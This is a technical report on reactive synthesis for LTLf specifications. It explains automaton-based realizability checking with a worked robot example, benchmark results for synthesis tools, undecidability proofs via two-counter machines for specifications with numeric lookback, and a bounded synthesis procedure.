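# Reactive synthesis over finite traces: undecidable realizability and AI controllers constrained by their own past outputs

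## What reactive synthesis asks, and how it is solved when there are finitely many states

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a description, written in a temporal logic, of how the controller should behave over time. The controller can be any program that repeatedly receives an input from its surroundings and responds with an output, such as a network protocol or the software that controls a robot. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner gave the problem its standard form in 1989, for systems that run forever. More recent work treats tasks that end.

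The first question in reactive synthesis is whether any controller can meet the specification whatever its surroundings do. This is called realizability. The answer also determines whether a shield, a component that replaces a learned policy's forbidden outputs, will always have a permitted output to use instead. If the controller and its task can be in only finitely many states, a fairly simple algorithm can always decide realizability.

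### Traces and the logic LTLf

A trace records the values of all variables at each time step of one run, in order. A finite trace has a last step. In the simplest setting, every variable is Boolean, so each step records only which variables are true and which are false.

Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi introduced linear temporal logic over finite traces, LTLf, in 2013. It adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

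- Xφ ("next"): there is a next step, and φ holds there.
- Gφ ("always"): φ holds at every step from now to the last.
- Fφ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that.

Because a trace ends, the logic also needs a weak next, X_w φ, which is true at the last step and otherwise means the same as Xφ. Some formulas change their meaning on finite traces. For example, "always eventually a" and "eventually always a" become equivalent, since both require a to hold at the last step. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) notes that LTLf has the same expressive power as first-order logic over finite traces and the star-free regular expressions. A device with a fixed, finite memory can therefore check any LTLf formula while reading a trace from left to right, and the solution method depends on this.

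### Two players, and who moves first

Reactive synthesis divides the variables between two players. The environment sets the inputs, x, and the controller sets the outputs, y. At each step the environment moves first, so the controller sees x before it chooses y. The environment may choose any inputs that the specification's assumptions allow, and the controller must satisfy the specification for all of them.

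Whether a controller can meet a specification may depend on who moves first. The documentation of *ltlfsynt*, a widely used synthesis tool from Spot, distinguishes Mealy controllers, which see the current input before they answer, from Moore controllers, which know only past inputs. *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example where this difference decides the outcome. One output signal must equal one of two input signals, and a third input selects which. A Mealy controller can copy the selected signal, but a Moore controller must choose its output before it sees the inputs, so the environment can choose inputs that make the output wrong at the first step. Some of the literature, especially work close to planning, lets the controller move first. From here on, this report assumes that the environment moves first, as Winkler (2025) does for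 specifications over numbers in *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)*.

A strategy is a rule that gives the controller's next output for every history of inputs. The history need not list past outputs, because the strategy and the inputs together determine them. A specification is realizable if there is a strategy such that, for every infinite sequence of inputs, the trace up to some step k satisfies the specification.

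The words "at some step k" mean that the controller decides when the trace ends. The environment can supply inputs forever, but it cannot end the run early or force the controller to continue after the specification holds. The step k may differ from one input sequence to another. Once the formula holds, the controller's output is "unconstrained", according to Spot's documentation. An "always" requirement on its own therefore constrains the controller little, because if the controller can respect it for a single step, it may stop there and win. Requirements of the form Gφ constrain the controller more when the specification also contains a task that takes time, such as F(parcel delivered), or a next operator that forces the run to continue.

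### Realizability and satisfiability

Satisfiability is a weaker property than realizability. A specification is satisfiable if some choice of values for all the variables, including the environment's, gives a trace that satisfies it. Every realizable specification is satisfiable, since any play of a winning strategy yields such a trace. Two of Winkler's examples show why a satisfiable specification may not be realizable. They use numbers instead of Booleans, and x̄ means the value of x one step ago.

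The formula G(y = x̄) requires the output at every step to equal the previous input. By convention, the constraint counts as true at the first step, which has no previous input. The formula is realizable because the controller has always already received the value it must output.

Now take X(ȳ = x), which requires the input at the second step to equal the output at the first. A trace satisfies this if, for example, y is 5 at the first step and x is 5 at the second. But the controller has no winning strategy, because the environment chooses its second input after the controller has committed to its first output, and it can choose any other number. Running longer does not help, because later steps cannot change whether the formula holds.

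The two formulas look almost the same, but they differ in which player has to match a value that has already been chosen. A satisfiability check cannot detect this difference.

### From a formula to an automaton

For Boolean variables, the standard solution turns the formula into a deterministic finite automaton. The automaton has a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the values read at this step. It is in an accepting state exactly when the trace read so far satisfies the formula.

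A robot at a series of junctions will serve as an example. At each junction an arrow lights up, pointing left or right (the input), and the robot then turns left or right (the output). Its task is to turn, at some junction, the way the arrow points. It must never turn left twice in a row, and it has just turned left when the run begins, so the first turn has to be a right. If a stands for "the arrow points left" and l for "the robot turns left", the specification is

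¬l ∧ G(l → X_w ¬l) ∧ F(l ↔ a).

The automaton is built by splitting every temporal operator into a part about the present step and a part about the rest of the trace. Fφ holds if φ or X(Fφ) holds now, and Gφ holds if both φ and X_w(Gφ) hold now. Once the values of the present step are known, the present parts reduce to true or false, leaving a formula about the remaining steps, which is the next state. For example, if the robot turns right while the arrow points left, the remaining formula is G(l → X_w ¬l) ∧ F(l ↔ a). The task is still unfinished, and the robot may turn left or right next. If it then turns left when the arrow points right, the remaining formula is the original one again.

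This gives four states. In "Free", the task is open and the last turn was not a left. In "Just left", the start state, the task is open and the last turn was a left. "Done" is the accepting state. The controller may stop there, so what would follow does not matter. "Broken" means two lefts in a row.

| State | Arrow left, turn left | Arrow left, turn right | Arrow right, turn left | Arrow right, turn right |
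|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just left (start) | Broken | Free | Broken | Done |
| Free | Done | Free | Just left | Done |
| Done | run over | run over | run over | run over |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

### Working backwards from acceptance

The automaton turns realizability into a game between the controller and its environment, played on the automaton's states. The two players together choose each transition, and the controller wins by reaching an accepting state. The algorithm starts from the accepting states and works backward to find every state from which the controller can force a win.

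The set starts with only Done. In the first round, the algorithm looks for states where the controller has, for every arrow, a turn that leads to Done. Free qualifies, because the robot can follow whichever arrow it sees. Just left does not, because when the arrow points left, a left turn leads to Broken and a right turn only to Free. Free is now in the set, so Just left qualifies in the second round, since a right turn leads to Done or Free whichever way the arrow points. No turn leads out of Broken, so the third round adds nothing and the computation stops. The start state is in the set, so the specification is realizable. The computation also gives a strategy, which is to turn right at the first junction and, if that did not match the arrow, follow the arrow at the second.

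Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, write the general procedure in two lines, where F is the set of accepting states:

Win₀ = F

Winᵢ₊₁ = Winᵢ ∪ Pre(Winᵢ)

Here Pre(S) is the controllable preimage of S. When the environment moves first, it contains every state from which, for each input, some output leads into S. When the sets stop growing, the result is the winning region, the set of all states from which the controller can guarantee the specification. Cao and colleagues let the controller move first, so their preimage swaps the quantifiers and requires a single output that leads into S for every input. This order makes the robot's specification unrealizable, because a robot that must choose its output before the arrow lights up can't be sure to match the arrow, even in Free, and so the first round adds no states to Done.

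In this example, constraining the controller by its own past outputs adds only one state to the automaton. Under the simpler rule "never turn left", the automaton needs only Free, Done and Broken, because earlier turns don't matter. The rule "never turn left twice in a row" also needs Just left, which records that the last output was a left turn. (The simpler rule makes the task impossible, because the environment can keep the arrow pointing left and the robot may never follow it. The backward computation therefore stops without adding Free.) More generally, remembering the previous values of m Boolean outputs multiplies the number of states by at most 2^m. This can be a large increase, but the number of states stays finite, so the algorithm still works.

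### Why the computation stops, and what it costs

Each round either adds at least one state to the winning set or ends the computation. With N non-accepting states, at most N rounds can add a state, so the computation always terminates.

The same count bounds the length of the strategy. A state that enters the winning region in round i has, for every input, an output leading to a state that entered earlier, so the controller can reach acceptance within i steps. If it can win at all, it can win within N steps against every environment. At each state outside the winning region, the environment has an input for which every output leads to another state outside, so it can prevent the run from ever reaching acceptance. For Boolean specifications, realizability therefore coincides with bounded realizability, which requires a strategy that always finishes within one fixed number of steps. If N is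 known, one could even search for strategies of length N without using the automaton.

However, N may be enormous. Every state is a Boolean combination of subformulas of the specification. With n subformulas, there are 2^n ways for them to be true or false, so at most 2^(2^n) combinations differ in meaning. The robot's formula has ten subformulas, counting the formula itself, so the bound is 2^1024, a number with 309 digits, but its automaton has only four states. Such a gap is typical, and *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) calls the doubly exponential blow-up rare in practice.

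De Giacomo and Vardi proved in 2015 that LTLf synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve it in time at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula, or 2 raised to a power that is itself exponential. It also means that every other problem solvable within such a time limit can be translated efficiently into an LTLf synthesis problem. A general synthesis method that was much faster in the worst case would therefore solve all of those problems much faster, which is known to be impossible. Almost all the running time is due to the automaton. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024), which calls the backward computation "backward search", notes that solving the game takes time linear in the number of states.

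### What current tools can do

Tool builders have therefore put most of their effort into the automaton. They have to deal with the number of transitions as well as the number of states. Twenty Boolean signals allow 1,048,576 combinations of values at every step, and this number doubles with each added signal for every specification, while the number of states blows up only for some. Most tools therefore store transitions as decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one signal at a time and share their common parts. Some tools split the formula, build small automata for the pieces and combine them. Others solve the game while constructing the automaton, because they may be able to determine who wins from the start state before building the rest.

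The ltlfsynt tool of Duret-Lutz and colleagues belongs to the on-the-fly group. It treats every node of the decision diagram as a position in the game, so the players choose the value of one signal at a time. As soon as the tool determines that either player can win from a position, it propagates that result back to earlier positions. Because it tracks the environment's wins as well as the controller's, it can stop early on unrealizable specifications.

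Duret-Lutz and colleagues ran ltlfsynt against seven other tools on 1,397 specifications from SYNTCOMP, the annual reactive synthesis competition, with limits of 15 minutes and 4 GB of memory per specification. The best setting of ltlfsynt decided 1,374 of them, finding 1,020 unrealizable and 354 realizable. The next best tool, Nike, decided 1,236. The totals hide large differences between types of specification:

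| Specifications decided | Random conjunctions (1,237) | Scalable patterns (40) | Two-player games (120) | All (1,397) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ltlfsynt, best setting | 1,235 | 40 | 99 | 1,374 |
| ltlfsynt, without preprocessing | 1,150 | 40 | 97 | 1,287 |
| Nike | 1,176 | 40 | 20 | 1,236 |
| Cynthia | 431 | 40 | 40 | 511 |

Nearly nine in ten of these specifications are random conjunctions. Their parts often share no outputs, so ltlfsynt's preprocessing can split them into independent problems. Without that step, Nike does slightly better than ltlfsynt on this group. The games are a harder test, and ltlfsynt solved 99 of the 120, while no other tool solved more than 40. Its running time can still grow quickly, though. In one family of games built around a counter, the on-the-fly version's time roughly tripled with each increase in size, from 43 seconds at size 16 to 121 at size 17 and 381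 at size 18.

Duret-Lutz, Fried and colleagues report in *Reactive Synthesis using MTBDDs* that ltlfsynt went on to win the 2025 competition. In the tool's documentation, the developers say they checked its yes-or-no answers against several other tools, but they describe its generation of controllers as not yet thoroughly tested and "highly experimental".

The bare verdict "unrealizable" is not much use to an engineer, and this problem motivates much of the 2026 work. Cao and colleagues took 1,145 unrealizable specifications from the competition's LTLf track, each a conjunction of 2 to 50 requirements, and looked for strategies that satisfy as many requirements as possible. One of their methods fixes in advance the most valuable set of requirements that the controller can guarantee together. The others maximise the total value the controller can guarantee, without fixing which requirements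 it will satisfy. Suppose a robot can either guarantee a visit to Room 1 or take a path on which the environment determines whether it visits Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. The first method picks Room 1, and the others pick the path, which guarantees two rooms. With a limit of 300 seconds, the first method solved 1,060 instances, and the three variants of the second approach solved 1,005, 1,006 and 1,008. Thirty instances ran out of time while the tool was still building automata. The more flexible objective produced a strictly better result on only 16 instances, so on these benchmarks the choice of objective seldom affected the result.

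Other extensions use the same methods. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) adds inputs that the controller cannot see, and ltlfsynt has supported this option since version 2.15 of Spot. De Giacomo and colleagues handle new goals that arrive while the controller is running, and show that this problem is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

### Numbers, theories and lookback

Boolean signals are poorly suited to describing budgets, temperatures, positions or account balances, so LTLf modulo theories replaces the propositions of LTLf with constraints such as x − y ≤ 2. A first-order theory is a set of axioms that fixes the meaning of symbols such as + and < in these constraints. The usual choice is linear arithmetic over the integers or the rationals, which has addition, comparison and multiplication by constants.

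Whether the variables range over integers or rationals can change whether a controller can satisfy the rules. Winkler repeats a pair of rules from earlier work: whenever x is below 2, y must be greater than 1 at the next step, and whenever x is at least 2, y must be less than x at the same step. If the environment sets x to 1 and then to 2, the controller needs a y strictly between 1 and 2 at the second step. It can choose 1.5 if rationals are allowed, but no integer works.

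Numbers alone do not defeat the automaton method. If every constraint concerns a single step, the automaton has to remember only which obligations are still open, and there are finitely many of those. The harder feature is lookback, a reference to a variable's value at the previous step, such as the x̄ and ȳ above. Without it a specification can hardly express how anything develops. Winkler's own example has a user, Alice, who runs a computing task in the cloud. Each day x is the amount of resources the system allocates and y is the bound that Alice requests. Alice wants to take tomorrow off, and so needs a bound today that will exceed tomorrow's use. Use is never negative and grows by at most 2 from one day to the next:

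G(x ≥ 0 ∧ x − x̄ ≤ 2) → X(ȳ > x).

This specification is realizable. Alice sets y to x + 3 on the first day, and the next day's x cannot reach y unless the environment violates its assumptions, in which case the specification holds anyway.

With Booleans, remembering the last output required one extra state. If the output is an integer, there is one state for every integer, so the argument that the winning set must stop growing no longer applies. For example, the environment might pick an integer x at the first step, which the controller must copy into y. The controller may then change y by at most 1 per step until y reaches 0. The backward computation starts with y = 0, then adds 1 and −1, then 2 and −2, and so on. The controller can win from every starting value, and each value is eventually added to the set. But every round adds new values, so the computation never ends, and no fixed number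 of steps is enough for every starting value.

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm always ends with the right answer. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm always ends when the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. Satisfiability with lookback over linear arithmetic is semi-decidable because a program can check for a satisfying trace of length 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Each check is decidable because linear arithmetic is. The search ends if a satisfying trace exists, but may run forever if none does.

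Winkler notes that realizability with lookback is undecidable, even over the integers and even when constraints only compare one variable with another or with a constant.

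## Why comparing values across time steps makes realizability undecidable

The usual way to prove that no algorithm solves a problem is a reduction, which translates every instance of a known undecidable problem into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. An algorithm for the new problem would then also decide the old one, which is impossible. For specifications with lookback, the old problem is whether a two-counter machine halts.

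### Two-counter machines

A two-counter machine is a program with two variables, c₁ and c₂, that hold non-negative integers of any size. The program is a numbered list of instructions, and there are only four kinds:

- add 1 to a counter and go to a given instruction;
- subtract 1 from a counter and go to a given instruction;
- go to one instruction if a counter is 0 and to another if it is not;
- halt.

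A configuration consists of the instruction number and the two counter values, and each configuration has exactly one successor until the machine halts. A program can always test a counter before subtracting from it, so we can assume without loss of generality that no machine subtracts from 0.

The halting problem is to decide whether a given machine, started with given counter values, ever reaches a halt instruction. If it does, running the machine will eventually show this. But if the machine is still running after a million steps, it might halt later or never halt.

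Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that these machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can. One counter can store several numbers as exponents, such as a, b and c in 2^a · 3^b · 5^c. To add 1 to a, the machine doubles the counter's value by emptying it into the other counter, adding 2 there for every 1 it removes.

No algorithm decides whether ordinary programs halt, by an argument dating back to Alan Turing in 1936. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text. D loops forever if P halts and halts if P does not. Given its own text, D halts exactly when H outputs that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D. Since two-counter machines can simulate any ordinary program, no algorithm decides whether they halt either.

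### A machine written as a specification

The simplest reduction uses integer addition. The controller owns three outputs: q, the number of the current instruction, and the counters c₁ and c₂. As an example, this machine moves the contents of c₁ to c₂:

1. If c₁ = 0, go to 4; otherwise go to 2.
2. Subtract 1 from c₁ and go to 3.
3. Add 1 to c₂ and go to 1.
4. Halt.

Suppose it starts with 2 in c₁ and 0 in c₂. The specification is

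(q = 1 ∧ c₁ = 2 ∧ c₂ = 0) ∧ X_w G(Rules) ∧ F(q = 4).

The first part fixes the starting configuration and the last part requires the machine to halt. Rules is the conjunction of four implications, one for each row of this table:

| If at the previous step | then at this step |
|---|---|
| q̄ = 1 and c̄₁ = 0 | q = 4, c₁ = c̄₁, c₂ = c̄₂ |
| q̄ = 1 and c̄₁ ≠ 0 | q = 2, c₁ = c̄₁, c₂ = c̄₂ |
| q̄ = 2 | q = 3, c₁ = c̄₁ − 1, c₂ = c̄₂ |
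| q̄ = 3 | q = 1, c₁ = c̄₁, c₂ = c̄₂ + 1 |

The weak next makes the rules start at the second step, because the first step has no previous values. The controller now has no freedom at all, and it must produce this trace:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| c₁ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

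At step 8 the goal holds, the controller ends the run, and the specification is realizable.

The same translation works for every machine, and the formula is about as long as the program. If the machine halts, the controller wins by listing the machine's configurations in order and stopping at the halt instruction. Conversely, suppose the controller has a winning strategy. Any trace it produces begins with the machine's starting configuration. The rules force each later step to be the successor of the one before, so the trace follows the machine's run until q first reaches the halt instruction. Since the trace satisfies the goal, q does reach it, and the machine halts. The specification is therefore realizable exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided realizability would decide the halting problem.

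Some machines that never halt are easy to recognise. If instruction 3 added 1 to c₁ instead of c₂, the example would return to its starting configuration every three steps, and a program could detect the repetition. If no counter could exceed 10, there would be finitely many configurations and every endless run would repeat one. With unbounded counters, a machine can run forever without repeating a configuration.

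Using counters this way is standard in temporal logic. For example, *Deterministic Temporal Logics and Interval Constraints* (2017) reproduces a theorem of Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet that integer constants in a logic's constraints are enough to program the increments and decrements of a two-counter machine.

### The controller's own past outputs are enough

The environment controls no variables in this specification, and every rule compares the controller's outputs with its outputs one step earlier. Constraining a controller by its own past outputs is therefore enough to make realizability undecidable, even without a hostile or unpredictable environment, provided that the outputs are unbounded integers and the constraints can use addition.

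When the environment has nothing to choose, a strategy is a single trace, and realizability is the same as satisfiability. The reduction therefore also proves that satisfiability is undecidable for LTLf with lookback over linear integer arithmetic. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022), in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces*, reach the same conclusion from numeric planning, the problem of deciding whether some sequence of permitted actions, which change numeric variables, leads from a starting state to a goal. Malte Helmert proved in 2002 that this problem is undecidable even for very simple actions. An LTLf formula with lookback can describe the starting state, the permitted actions and the goal.

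Gnad, Helmert and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *Planning over Integers*, that planning is undecidable even with only two numeric variables and one variable with finitely many values, where conditions compare one numeric variable with a constant and actions only add constants. The specification above also has two numeric variables, c₁ and c₂, which are unbounded, and one variable with finitely many values, q. The finite variable matters in planning, since Helal and Lakemeyer (2025), in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*, found an algorithm for problems with exactly two numeric variables and no others.

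### Searching for a satisfying trace

Geatti and colleagues built a practical version of the search that makes satisfiability semi-decidable for any decidable theory. It constructs a tree in which each branch is a candidate trace, splitting the temporal operators as the automaton construction for Boolean formulas does. Each variable gets a separate copy for every step, so a branch of k steps becomes one arithmetic formula over k copies of the variables. If a solver finds that formula satisfiable and nothing remains to be fulfilled later, the procedure accepts the branch, and the values form a satisfying trace. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the procedure abandons the branch. The tool BLACK implements this procedure and searches to increasing depth, so it cannot miss a satisfying trace by following an endless branch.

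For an unsatisfiable formula, the search may never stop, even if a person can see the answer immediately. *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x starts below 0 and never increases, y starts at 1 and increases at every step, and this must continue until x equals y. The two can never be equal, but every finite stretch of the trace obeys the rules as long as the equality can be postponed, so the procedure never finds a contradiction and one branch grows forever. Geatti and colleagues added a rule that prunes such branches and proved that the construction then always ends for several classes of formula. No pruning rule can achieve this for all formulas, because it would decide satisfiability, which is undecidable in general.

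Even semi-decidability depends on traces being finite. On infinite traces, a formula can require a counter machine to return to some instruction infinitely often, and no finite part of a run can confirm that it does. *Constraint LTL Satisfiability Checking without Automata* (2012) notes that satisfiability over infinite traces is Σ¹₁-hard once constraints can refer to differences between integers. Problems this hard are much harder than the halting problem and have no semi-decision procedure.

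### An environment that chooses one number

Realizability is harder than satisfiability on finite traces too. Take any two-counter machine and let the environment choose an integer x at the first step. If x is negative, the controller wins at once. Otherwise it must run the machine as before while also maintaining a timer t, which starts at x and falls by 1 at every step. Writing h for the halt instruction, replace the goal by

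(q ≠ h) U (t = 0),

so the timer must reach 0 before the machine halts.

If the machine never halts, the controller wins for every x by running the machine until the timer reaches 0. If the machine halts at step m, the environment wins by choosing x = m, because the timer is still above 0 when the machine halts. So this specification is realizable exactly when the machine never halts.

Suppose some procedure eventually confirmed every realizable specification, even if it ran forever on the others. Applied to these specifications, it would identify every machine that never halts. Running each machine would identify those that do halt. Doing both at once would decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so realizability with addition and lookback is not even semi-decidable.

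The controller in this game needs x + 1 steps, and x can be any number, so the specification is never boundedly realizable. In the first reduction, if the machine halts, the controller has a strategy of fixed length, so that reduction also proves that bounded realizability is undecidable. However, a search through longer and longer strategies can still confirm every specification that is boundedly realizable.

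### Doing without addition

Both specifications so far use addition to express that a number changes by exactly 1. Winkler's claim is stronger because it covers constraints that only compare a variable with another variable or a constant. A formula using only these constraints can require c₁ > c̄₁, but it cannot directly limit how far c₁ has risen.

On a single trace, this limitation is enough to restore decidability. *Constraint LTL Satisfiability Checking without Automata* credits Demri and D'Souza (2007) with proving that satisfiability over infinite traces is decidable when values can be compared only by order and equality, and Geatti and colleagues prove a similar result for finite traces. A proof that realizability is undecidable here must therefore rely on the second player.

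A specification that can only compare integers, not add them, can still penalize a player for changing a number by more than 1. It requires the player to change the number and lets the other player win by naming an integer strictly between the old and new values. If no such integer exists, the two values are exactly 1 apart. *Realizability Problem for Constraint LTL* (Bhaskar and Praveen, 2022) illustrates this with a small game on infinite traces. The controller wins if it lowers y at every step and the environment's next x never falls strictly between the last two values of y. Over the integers, the controller can win by choosing 0, −1, −2 and so on, which leaves no gaps. Over the rationals, every decrease leaves a gap, so the environment can always win by choosing a number in it. Over the natural numbers, the controller loses because it runs out of smaller numbers.

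### Bhaskar and Praveen's Theorem 1

Bhaskar and Praveen study Constraint LTL, a temporal logic over infinite traces in which constraints may compare values a bounded number of steps apart. They prove in Theorem 1 that realizability is undecidable for this logic over the integers, or the natural numbers, with only order and equality. This holds even if the formula can compare only one variable per player across steps, although the environment also needs some variables that it compares only within a step.

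In the reduction, the environment runs the machine and the controller looks for mistakes. The environment's main variable is x and the controller's is y. Positions are numbered from 0, and the difference x − y represents counter c₁ at even positions and counter c₂ at odd positions. After the two positions that set up the counters, the environment also picks the machine's next transition at every second position. It needs the extra variables for this because it selects a transition by making a particular pair of them equal.

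The controller must keep y constant as long as there is no mistake to catch, so a counter changes only when x does. Suppose y is 5 and the counters are 2 and 0. Then x is 7 at even positions and 5 at odd ones. To add 1 to c₂, the environment raises x from 5 at one odd position to 6 at the next.

The controller wins if the environment makes any of the mistakes listed in the winning condition. These include picking two transitions at once, picking one that cannot follow the last, and leaving x unchanged when the transition calls for an increase. Order and equality are enough to express all of these. The remaining mistake is moving x in the right direction but too far. Suppose the environment raises x from 5 to 8 instead of to 6. The controller sees the 8 before it answers, sets y to 6 or 7, and wins because y lies strictly between the old and new values of x. If x had gone up by only 1, there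 would have been no integer between the two values.

To avoid losing, the environment must therefore simulate the machine correctly. Against a correct simulation, the controller wins only if the machine visits a halting state infinitely often. Whether a counter machine does this is also undecidable.

The method depends on the gaps between integers. Over the rationals, the controller could find a value between any two different values of x, so it would flag correct steps as well as wrong ones. The theorem also needs constraints that compare both players' values across time steps. Bhaskar and Praveen prove that the problem becomes decidable if only the controller's values can be compared this way.

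### Halting once instead of infinitely often

Winkler cites Theorem 1 for finite traces, where a machine cannot halt infinitely often. On such a trace, "always eventually halting" only requires the machine to be halting at the last step. The controller decides when the trace ends, so the machine only needs to reach the halt instruction once.

The following specification carries out this change. It is an adaptation of Bhaskar and Praveen's reduction, not their own formula. It gives each counter its own input, x₁ or x₂, because lookback reaches back only one step and their alternating positions require two. The environment also sets q, the instruction number. The counters are x₁ − y and x₂ − y, and the specification is

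(q = 1 ∧ x₁ = x₂) → (y = x₁ ∧ X((y = ȳ) U (M ∨ C ∨ H))).

The first step sets both counters to 0. After that, the controller must keep y constant until one of three things happens:

- M: the environment makes a visible mistake. It goes to the wrong instruction, changes the wrong input, or moves the right input in the wrong direction or not at all.
- C: the controller catches a jump, because y lies strictly between x̄₁ and x₁ or between x̄₂ and x₂.
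- H: the machine halts, so q is a halt instruction.

M checks whether a counter was 0 at the previous step by comparing x̄₁ or x̄₂ with ȳ, so it doesn't use the current y. The printed formulas in Bhaskar and Praveen's proof compare x with the current y when they check a zero test. Because the controller chooses that value last, it could change y to make a correct test look like a mistake. Using the previous values prevents this.

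Suppose the machine halts. The controller copies x₁ into y and then keeps y constant. If the environment makes a visible mistake, the controller stops and wins. If an input jumps by more than 1, the controller moves y into the gap and wins. Otherwise the inputs follow the machine's run exactly, and the controller wins when the machine halts.

Suppose instead that the machine never halts. The environment simulates it correctly, so M and H never hold. The controller cannot make C true either, because the inputs never move by more than 1. If the controller changes y, it breaks the "until" requirement and cannot repair it later. If it keeps y constant, it waits forever. The specification is therefore realizable exactly when the machine halts. Its constraints only compare a variable with another variable or with a constant, and if the machine halts, the controller again has a strategy of fixed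 length, so bounded realizability is undecidable even without addition.

An earlier proof in *Church Synthesis on Register Automata over Linearly Ordered Data Domains* (Exibard, Filiot and Khalimov, 2020) supports this adaptation. It uses a condition that requires only one halt. The specifications are register automata, finite automata that can store numbers and compare new numbers with them. The traces are infinite, but each win is settled after finitely many steps, as in LTLf synthesis.

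This proof also reverses the players' roles, so the controller runs the machine and the environment checks it. To add 1 to a counter, the controller proposes a number larger than the stored one, and the environment wins if it can name a number strictly between the two. If it cannot, the automaton stores the proposed number as the new counter value. A controller that runs the machine correctly therefore has to choose each output exactly 1 above or below one of its own earlier outputs. The environment's answers enforce this, so the specification doesn't need an addition operator.

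### Individual specifications can still have answers

Undecidability means that no single algorithm can decide realizability for all specifications with lookback, but it does not make the answer for any particular specification unknowable. Alice's cloud specification is realizable and X(ȳ = x) is not, and both facts can be proved in a few lines. For any one specification, either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" is correct, but it may be hard to find out which.

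Gnad and colleagues use a result about generalizations of the Collatz rule, which halves a number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. John Conway proved in 1987 that there is a single rule of this type, with more cases and other constants, for which no algorithm can decide for every starting number n whether applying the rule repeatedly reaches 1. A specification can require the controller to start at n, follow Conway's rule and reach 1. These specifications differ only in n, and each is either realizable or not, but no algorithm gives the right answer for all of them.

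The original Collatz rule shows how hard a single short specification can be. Let the environment choose a positive integer x at the first step. The controller must copy x into y, then update y by the Collatz rule until it reaches 1. A second output z, with y equal to 2z or 2z + 1, lets the formula distinguish even from odd. This specification is realizable exactly if the Collatz conjecture is true, meaning that every positive integer eventually reaches 1. ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents develop and check proofs, lists a result from September 2026 that some fixed positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, but the conjecture remains open. A proof or a counterexample would settle whether this specification is realizable, even though no algorithm can decide realizability in general.

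If a fixed set of axioms implies only true statements about realizability, it leaves the realizability of some specifications unsettled. Otherwise, a program could decide realizability by listing all possible proofs in order of length until it found one that proved or refuted the realizability of the specification it was given. No such program can exist, because realizability is undecidable. Adding more axioms can settle some of the remaining specifications, but never all of them.

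## A synthesis procedure that is complete when the strategy length is bounded

Realizability is undecidable in general for specifications with lookback, but a procedure can still find every strategy that always finishes within some fixed number of steps. Winkler gives such a procedure and describes it as the first for full LTLf modulo theories with lookback. Like the algorithm for Boolean specifications, it works backwards from acceptance, but it replaces sets of automaton states with arithmetic formulas, each of which can describe infinitely many situations.

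Alice's cloud example shows each step. Her bound y today must exceed tomorrow's demand x, which is never negative and rises by at most 2 a day. The procedure doesn't allow a constraint to look back from the first step, so the growth rule starts on the second day:

(G(x ≥ 0) ∧ X_w G(x − x̄ ≤ 2)) → X(ȳ > x).

Writing the implication as a disjunction gives

F(x < 0) ∨ XF(x − x̄ > 2) ∨ X(ȳ > x).

Alice therefore wins if demand is ever negative, if it ever jumps by more than 2, or if the second day's demand is below the first day's bound.

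### Progressing the formula

The first step is progression, which replaces the formula after each time step with what remains to be satisfied. We used progression to build the robot's automaton, and it works almost the same way with numeric variables. At this stage, the procedure ignores the arithmetic in each constraint and treats the constraint as a proposition that is true or false at a given step. The example has three constraints, so a step has at most eight combinations of truth values, even though x and y can take infinitely many values.

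If demand is negative on the first day, Alice has already won. Otherwise what remains is F(x < 0 ∨ x − x̄ > 2) ∨ (ȳ > x). Continuing in this way gives three nodes besides Done:

| Node | What remains to be satisfied | Goes to Done if | Otherwise goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the whole formula | x < 0 | Bound set |
| Bound set | F(x < 0 ∨ x − x̄ > 2) ∨ (ȳ > x) | x < 0, x − x̄ > 2 or ȳ > x | Missed |
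| Missed | F(x < 0 ∨ x − x̄ > 2) | x < 0 or x − x̄ > 2 | Missed |

At Missed, the second day's demand has reached Alice's bound, and she can win only if the environment breaks one of its rules.

Winkler takes progression from *LTLf Synthesis as AND-OR Graph Search* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2022). Anyone implementing it should use that paper's rule for negated constraints, because a misprint in Winkler's version makes a negated constraint always false.

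### Separating what is already fixed from what the controller can influence

In each step, the environment moves before the controller, so the procedure splits each transition in two. The first half depends on the constraints that contain only x, x̄ and ȳ. Once the environment has chosen x, the controller can no longer affect whether these hold. The second half depends on the constraints that contain the current y.

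The constraint ȳ > x belongs to the first half, although y is Alice's variable, because she chose ȳ the day before. Without lookback, a constraint that contains one of the controller's variables is always one that the controller can still influence. (Winkler's worked example places ȳ > x in the second half, contrary to the definition. The result is the same because the current y does not occur in it.)

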